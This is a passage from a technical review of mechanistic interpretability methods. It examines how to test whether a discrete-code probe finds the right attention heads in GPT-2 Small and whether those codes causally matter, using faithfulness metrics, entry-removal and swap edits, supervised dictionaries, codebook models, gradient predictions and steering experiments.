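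For indirect objects, Wang and colleagues' circuit and O'Neill and Bui's probe are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by swapping in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which remove, among other things, "the fact that a name is duplicated". O'Neill and Bui's negatives also have three different names. Both methods search for heads that behave differently when the repeat disappears, so some agreement is expected, and it can't show whether the codes represent more than a repeat. The greater-than result is better evidence in this respect, because Hanna and colleagues used start years ending in "01", which keep the century repeated, while the probe's usual negatives break the repeat.

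The accepted lists have their own faults. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit fails the most demanding of their tests. The circuit also includes backup name mover heads, which move the name only when a researcher disables the regular name movers. A probe that reads the undisturbed model can score lower for leaving these heads out, even though it fairly describes what normally happens. The main version of the greater-than circuit starts at the heads that read the year and doesn't trace the computation back to the input tokens.

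Other methods also identify different sets of heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* identifies 5.10 as an induction head where Wang and colleagues list 6.9. Swapping one head in the list of 26 could change the probe's AUC by up to about 0.05, or three times the standard deviation between its runs on that task. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each combination of method and metric finds a different, incomplete subset of the indirect-object heads.

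The accepted circuits are still useful. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, replaced all activations outside the published indirect-object circuit with activations from other prompts, and the circuit still gave the full model's answer on 99% of held-out prompts. A high AUC against the circuit's list of heads is decent evidence that the probe finds heads involved in the task, but it is weak evidence about any single head near the cut-off and very little evidence about what a code stands for.

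### Compiled models and newer benchmarks

Using a compiled model avoids arguments about who drew up the list. O'Neill and Bui report a perfect AUC on four models built with the compiler from *Tracr* (2023). This result seems weaker once you account for how their edited negative examples affect the count, though at first it looks like the strongest in the preprint.

An idle part has all-zero weights, so it outputs the same vector, and therefore gets the same code, on every positive example. It can have at most one positive-only code. A working part can have many, because its vectors vary on the positive examples but are all zeros on the negatives, where O'Neill and Bui erased its output. The count was therefore almost certain to separate the two kinds of part, and checking which parts' vectors vary on the positive examples would probably have worked just as well. A fairer test would change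 the inputs and leave the activations unmodified.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that even a fair test on compiled models may not carry over to transformers that learned from data. *InterpBench* (2024) partly addresses this problem by training 85 small transformers so that chosen heads implement the components of a compiled program. It also includes one model built around a simplified indirect-object circuit. The models have up to four heads per layer, which lets the designers deliberately leave some heads out of the circuit. A probe that lists one of those heads as part of the circuit is therefore wrong.

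Researchers could also use these models to learn what a code means, which a list of heads can't show. Each chosen head corresponds to a known part of a program, so researchers know what value it should carry on every input. They can then vary that value, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the codes track it, which isn't possible with GPT-2 Small.

The benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly add breadth. *MIB* (2025) compares methods over a range of tasks and models, and notes that the tasks with hand-made circuits are relatively simple. *CircuitKIT* (2026) gives different discovery methods a common format and reports the overlap in components separately from how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, since one can be high when the other is low. Geng and colleagues checked ten of the InterpBench circuits and found that they give the full model's answers on 97–100% of held-out prompts,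 so those ten are a good place to start.

O'Neill and Bui also use an acronym task that would suit this probe especially well. A language model predicts the letters of an acronym, and the published circuit consists of eight whole attention heads. O'Neill and Bui tuned nothing on this task. A researcher could choose every setting using the original three tasks, write matched negative prompts, and run the probe on acronyms once.

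## Intervening on the codes to test the mechanism

Testing whether a probe picks the right heads takes a different experiment from testing whether its codes correspond to what those heads do. A researcher can test the choice of heads by replacing their whole outputs and measuring the model's behaviour. Testing a code requires changing a head's output along only one dictionary entry.

### Do the selected heads matter?

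O'Neill and Bui ran the first kind of experiment. They kept the outputs of the heads their probe selected and replaced every other head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt.

For indirect objects, they measured the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and

logit difference = logit of the right name − logit of the giver's name.

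Raising e to this power gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so GPT-2 Small's average of 3.55 means it typically gives "Sam" about 35 times the probability of "Elon". For the greater-than task, they used Hanna and colleagues' metric, the difference in probability between valid and invalid end years.

Faithfulness puts both measures on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

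Here m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score with only the circuit's heads intact, and m(∅) is the score with no head intact. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The faithfulness values below come from applying this formula to the published scores.

| Heads left intact | Logit difference, indirect objects | Faithfulness | Probability difference, greater-than | Faithfulness |
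|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.55 | 1 | 76.96% | 1 |
| Selected by the probe | 3.62 | 1.01 | 76.54% | 1.00 |
| Hand-found circuit | 4.11 | 1.08 | 71.30% | 0.95 |
| Random set | −2.23 | 0.19 | −37.91% | 0.02 |
| None | −3.55 | 0 | −40.32% | 0 |

The selected heads clearly matter as a group. On the indirect-object task, the model with only 40 heads intact behaves almost exactly as it does with all 144, and its score stays closer to normal than with the 26 heads of the hand-found circuit. A faithfulness above 1 is no better than 1, because the circuit is meant to reproduce the model, not improve it. The greater-than circuit beats the full model only on the sharpness of the cut-off between invalid and valid years (5.76% against 5.57%), and its probability difference is slightly lower, although O'Neill and Bui write that it significantly surpasses the full model.

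The baselines make the results look a little stronger than they are. A corrupted prompt with three different names should leave the model roughly undecided between Elon and Sam, so the logit difference should be near zero. The reported −3.55 is instead the normal score with its sign reversed, which suggests that the corrupted prompts in this test made Sam the giver and Elon the right answer. With this baseline, a circuit that left the model completely undecided would still have a faithfulness of 0.5.

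O'Neill and Bui call their random sets "random complements", so they probably drew them from the heads the probe had rejected. Such sets lack the important heads by construction. A harder control would draw from all 144 heads and match the selected set layer by layer.

O'Neill and Bui also measured faithfulness at every other cut-off, and the probe's ranking matched or beat edge attribution patching at all of them. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how important each connection is. These results are better evidence than those for the 40 heads, because O'Neill and Bui had fitted that cut-off to the accepted circuit.

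These results don't depend on what the codes mean. The experiment uses the probe only to get a list of heads, then replaces whole outputs of 768 numbers. A dictionary of meaningless directions that produced the same list would give the same logit difference of 3.62. The simple baseline that compares average outputs could also produce a similar list without a dictionary. O'Neill and Bui name the interpretability of the codes as a limitation and leave mapping them to concepts for later work.

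### Removing or swapping one entry

To edit a code, the researcher first writes the head's output at one position as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. Suppose the head's code on a positive prompt is j, with coefficient zⱼ. Removing the entry gives

x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ,

and swapping it for the entry k that the head uses on the paired negative prompt gives

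x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ + z′ₖdₖ,

where z′ₖ is the coefficient on the negative prompt. Both edits leave e and all the other entries as they were. Removal is simpler, but it can produce an output that the later layers never normally receive. A swap stays closer to normal outputs, though it tests the loss of one entry and the arrival of another at the same time.

The full test then goes as follows:

1. Freeze the dictionary, the heads and the selected codes, and take prompts that played no part in choosing them.
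2. Edit the head's output on each positive prompt that has a selected code, and let the later layers run.
3. Record the logit difference, along with some outputs that the edit should not affect.
4. Add the entry to the same head's output on the paired negative prompts, and record the same things.
5. Repeat all of this with control entries.

A control entry should come from the same head as the selected code, be active about as often, and have a similar coefficient, but it should have no particular link with positive prompts. All entries have length one, so the coefficient is the size of the edit. Without matching coefficients, a selected code could look important merely because its coefficient is larger. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used such controls for its removal test.

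Random directions of the same size are a weaker control, because a dictionary can beat them and still be a poor tool. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), all 15 dictionaries steered the model's output better than random directions did, but 13 of them did worse than the difference between two average activations, which takes one subtraction to compute. A test of codes in GPT-2 Small should include the same baseline, the head's average output on positive prompts minus its average on negative ones. The test also needs more than one fitted dictionary, because changing only the random seed in the astronomy study moved a dictionary's result by up to 18.4 percentage points. This agrees with Li's finding that matched features from different seeds often have different effects when removed.

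### Three codes in one invented head

The results of the test bear on three properties:

- A code is necessary if removing its entry weakens the behaviour on positive prompts by more than removing a control entry does.
- It is sufficient if adding its entry to negative prompts produces the behaviour, or a good part of it.
- It is specific if the same edits do little to outputs that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

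In the invented results below, a researcher edits one head on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The logit difference in both columns is the logit for Sam minus the logit for Elon. Before the edit, the two names have nearly equal logits on the negative prompts. The last column shows how much worse the model predicts other text after an entry is removed. It covers only text in which that entry is active, since removing an inactive entry would change nothing.

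| Edit | Positive prompts, entry removed | Negative prompts, entry added | Added loss on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Whole head output swapped between the pair | 2.50 | 0.70 | – |
| Entry 18 | 2.70 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Entry 73 | 3.42 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Entry 140 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Control entries, average of 20 | 3.40 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

All three numbered entries belong to positive-only codes, so a count of codes treats them alike.

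Removing entry 18 lowers the logit difference by 0.80, compared with 0.10 for a typical control, so the effect to report is 0.70. If the difference between the two edits has a standard deviation of 1.5 across pairs, the standard error of its mean is 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect. Swapping the head's whole output lowers the logit difference by 1.00, so entry 18 accounts for most of what the head contributes. Adding entry 18 to negative prompts has an effect of 0.40, about two thirds of the 0.60 from adding the whole output. The damage elsewhere is no greater than for the controls, so entry 18 passes all three tests.

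Entry 73 appears only on positive prompts, but removing it has no more effect than removing a control. It marks the prompts without contributing to the answer. Entry 140 would pass a test that checked only necessity, since removing it lowers the score by 0.90. But adding it has almost no effect, and removing it harms the model's predictions on other text 15 times as much as removing a control does. It probably carries information that many computations use, such as where a sentence begins.

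The result for entry 73 is less certain than the one for entry 18, because the model may compensate for a removal, as the backup name movers do for the regular ones. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features that stand for a single word in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. The expected effect of removing such a feature is obvious, and removal significantly lowered the model's logit for the word in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because other features could do the same job.

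The effects were also often small. Over half of the features in Cho and colleagues' comparison of word types stood for content nouns, and removing one of these changed the logit by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases. A researcher who finds that a single code is not necessary should therefore remove related codes together before concluding that the head doesn't use them.

### Fitting codes that can go back into the model

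The codes of the ten-prompt probe don't allow the edits described above, for three reasons.

The first obstacle is that an average over tokens doesn't determine the right edit at each token. Suppose a prompt has 15 tokens and an entry contributes zd to a head's average output. Subtracting zd at every token removes that contribution, and so does subtracting 15zd at a single token, but the two edits would have very different effects on the model.

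The researcher should fit the dictionary to a head's outputs at the relevant position, which is the final "to" for a name mover and the second "Elon" for a duplicate token head. If that position is unknown, the researcher can fit the dictionary to outputs at every position and edit the entry wherever it is active. That gives 15 times as many vectors per prompt, but they come from the same sentences, so the fit still needs more than ten prompts.

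The second obstacle is that the code contains no coefficient, so the researcher doesn't know how much to subtract, and no other entries, some of which may carry the same information. Saving the coefficients solves the problem of size. For the other entries there are two options:

- Refit the dictionary by vector quantisation, so that there are no other entries to edit, and accept that each entry is likely to mix several features.
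- Keep a dictionary with several active entries, and edit every entry whose coefficient differs between the paired prompts. This mixes features less, but then the test is about a set of entries and no longer about the integer code.

The third obstacle is the reconstruction error e. If the model's information about the repeated name is mostly in e, removing an entry will have little effect even though the head is essential. A researcher can check this with two replacements. Feeding the later layers only the reconstruction x̂ shows whether the behaviour survives without e. Replacing x̂ with its average over all prompts, while keeping each prompt's own e, shows whether e alone is enough to produce the behaviour. If the model still names the right person in the second case, the dictionary has missed the information needed to do so, and it needs more entries, more prompts or a separate fit for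 each head.

The result also depends on which version of the output the researcher edits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edits the reconstruction for indirect-object prompts, moving the coefficients of selected features towards their values on a "donor" prompt with a different answer. This edit changes the features but also discards the reconstruction error e. The study therefore includes a control that copies a prompt's own coefficients back into the reconstruction, which leaves the features unchanged. It counts an edit as a success only if the donor's answer becomes more likely than the original answer with the donor's coefficients, and the original answer remains more likely in the control. It selects and tests the features on separate templates and words.

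### A supervised dictionary as the benchmark

Even a well-designed edit needs a standard of comparison. If swapping a code changes the answer on 40% of prompts, that could be a poor result or the best any single entry could achieve. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) provides a standard for the indirect-object task by building a dictionary from labels.

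They described each prompt by three attributes: the giver's name, the recipient's name and which of the two comes first. For each value v of an attribute, the dictionary contains one vector,

u_v = average activation over prompts with value v − average activation over all prompts.

Adding an activation's three vectors to the overall average gives its reconstruction. Changing an attribute from v to w is then a matter of arithmetic:

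x′ = x − u_v + u_w

To judge the edit, they compared it with a second run in which they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the new value. For the recipient's name and the order of the names, the two runs produced the same next word more than 80% of the time at each group of heads they tested. The test was less informative for the giver's name, because the model often produced the matching word without any edit.

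SAEs did worse. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each location in the circuit, so they could put each edited activation back where it came from. For each prompt, they searched for the few features whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the target, without requiring the features to be interpretable. Using SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, they could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient's name with two to six changes. Using SAEs trained on general web text, they often needed 32 or more changes to have a detectable effect.

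The SAEs trained on the task also did much better than SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found near ties between trained and random dictionaries on causal editing. The limit on the number of changes probably makes this test harder for random directions. But the random dictionaries did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, so training on a lot of general text had not made the directions more useful for this task than random ones.

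They found that the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with no clear meaning in common. This looks like memorisation, so they compared SAEs trained with different seeds and on different sets of prompts. The features were more similar across SAEs than expected by chance, so overfitting was not the whole cause. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, they showed that an SAE with many random directions could get a lower loss than one with the two correct directions, even with unlimited data.

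The same splitting could explain why the leading head in the ten-prompt probe has at least 35 positive-only codes. If many codes stand for one property, removing any one of them will affect only a few prompts, so the researcher should edit the whole group by replacing whichever selected code is active on each prompt.

Another swap can test whether the codes in the group are interchangeable. The researcher takes two positive prompts with different positive-only codes and exchanges the entries. If both codes mean only that the first name is repeated, the logit difference should hardly change. If they stand for particular names, the exchange should change which name the model prefers.

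The supervised dictionary can measure only the attributes that a person thought of, so a code could be a useful part of the model's computation and still match none of them. The labels are also used to build the vectors, so the vectors need testing on new prompts as much as the codes do.

### Models that run on codes

A more radical way to avoid these obstacles is to make the codes part of the model. Tamkin and colleagues placed codebooks inside transformers and continued training so that the models could adapt. At each codebook, the model finds the k code vectors most similar in direction to its activation and passes on only their sum, so later layers receive neither the reconstruction error nor the strength of the activation. With k = 1, the integer code fully determines what that component passes on.

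The test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each with ten possible next states. The model learned codes for individual states. Replacing the codes in the last three feed-forward layers with those for another state moved the model's predictions almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Changing the codes in a single feed-forward layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. Testing only one layer at a time could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that the codes hardly mattered.

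The constraint reduces the model's accuracy by an amount that depends on where the codebooks are. On the artificial sequences, the original model produced valid transitions 96.8% of the time. With a single code per attention head, the rate was 96.4%, but adding codebooks to the feed-forward layers reduced it to 63.7%. Using 128 codes at a time raised it to 95.8%, but each activation was then a sum of 128 vectors instead of one readable code.

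Ordinary text was more difficult. A 410-million-parameter language model predicted 50.5% of next tokens correctly after fine-tuning without codebooks, and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head. A 160-million-parameter model without codebooks did as well as the larger model with them.

A codebook model also differs from the model it started as. If its codes pass every test, they explain how the adapted model does the task, but GPT-2 Small might do it another way. When Tamkin and colleagues fitted codebooks without letting the rest of the model adapt, performance was much worse. This suggests that the original model uses much of the information the codes discard, which would limit any discrete-code probe of a finished model.

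### When activation scores predict the effect of an edit

The number of edits grows quickly with the number of heads, codes and controls, so it would help to know in advance which codes are worth testing. A count of positive-only codes uses only activations and labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores computed this way generally can't determine what an edit will do.

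Suppose two numbers in an activation are equal on every natural prompt, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly, but changing that number alone won't change the output. Testing on more natural prompts won't reveal the mistake, because the two numbers never differ on them.

The missing information is in the model's gradient ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output F changes with each number in the activation. For an edit that adds a vector Δ, the predicted effect is

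α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F.

To remove entry j, the researcher uses Δ = −zⱼdⱼ at every position where the entry is active. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradients for all entries.

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient prediction with one from a linear probe, using GPT-2 and three larger models on tasks that included indirect objects. When removing a single SAE feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would go up or down in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

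On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted practically no change for about a third of the selected features, even though they had a noticeable effect according to the gradient. Nearly all of these features were active only earlier in the prompt, and the probe read only the last token. A discrete-code probe that reads only the last token would also miss them.

Guo and colleagues split the error of the probe's prediction into three parts, which shows when the prediction can be trusted. The first part disappears if the output responds linearly to the activation, or if the activations are normally distributed. The second disappears if the edit changes the activation in the same pattern as natural variation does, so that nothing else normally changes along with the code. The third disappears if the size of the edit is uncorrelated with the model's sensitivity to it. Most of the positive-only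 codes in the ten-prompt probe are rare, and removing a rare code can easily violate this last condition, because the edit is zero on most prompts and the few others may be unusual.

Scores from activations can still help identify candidates. One sensible procedure is to rank every code that passes the held-out and shuffled-label tests by α on the selection prompts, then make real edits on the judging prompts. The extra computation is minor for 500 short prompts and GPT-2 Small. On every model and task in Guo and colleagues' experiments, features chosen by α had larger effects on held-out prompts than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

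The gradient is reliable only for fairly small edits. When activations were pushed along a feature to five times its largest observed value, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. A large α is also not evidence of specificity, because an entry that damages the model in general can have one.

### What changes as the edit gets stronger

Steering means adding a multiple of an entry's direction, c · d, to the activation at every token while the model generates text. A negative c suppresses the entry's contribution. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied c over a wide range and found that a label based on the texts that most activate a feature can fail at higher steering strengths.

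One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. If the label described the feature's effect, a positive c should have produced more disclaimers, but the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4% at c = 500, and the model began to write about its own deep contemplation. Only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and made the model use "we" in every answer, while the variety of its vocabulary hardly changed.

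An integer code doesn't specify a strength, so anyone who intervenes on it has to choose one. The coefficients on real prompts show the normal range of strengths, and testing several values within that range is better than testing one. If the effect reverses outside the range, that doesn't refute the code's label, but it limits the label to strengths within the range.

Comparisons between suppressing one feature and suppressing several need to account for the size of the edit. On Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, and in 7 of 72 answers the model filled an otherwise normal structure with meaningless placeholders. Suppressing any one of the three at the same c left unrelated tasks intact. They then tried five other sets of three features, matched on the total size of the edit and on how close the directions were to perpendicular. None of the 360 answers contained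 placeholders, so this effect seems specific to the original three features. However, the other sets caused more answers with long runs of repeated words or characters than the original set did.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in the same comparison came mostly from the size of the edit. Suppressing three features together damaged 21% of answers to unrelated requests, while suppressing one feature at the same c damaged none. But adding three directions makes a larger edit than adding one. When the researchers increased the single-feature edit to the same total size, it damaged 12.5% of answers, which is not clearly different from 21% with 24 answers in each group. Edits of that size in random directions damaged none of 120 answers.

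They also found that the usual check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and long runs of repetition, could detect no damage even when the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. The logit difference can also fail to reveal broken output. It can fall to zero because the model no longer distinguishes the giver from the recipient, or because it no longer predicts a name at all. Recording the total probability on the two names separates these cases, since it should stay high in the first and collapse in the second.
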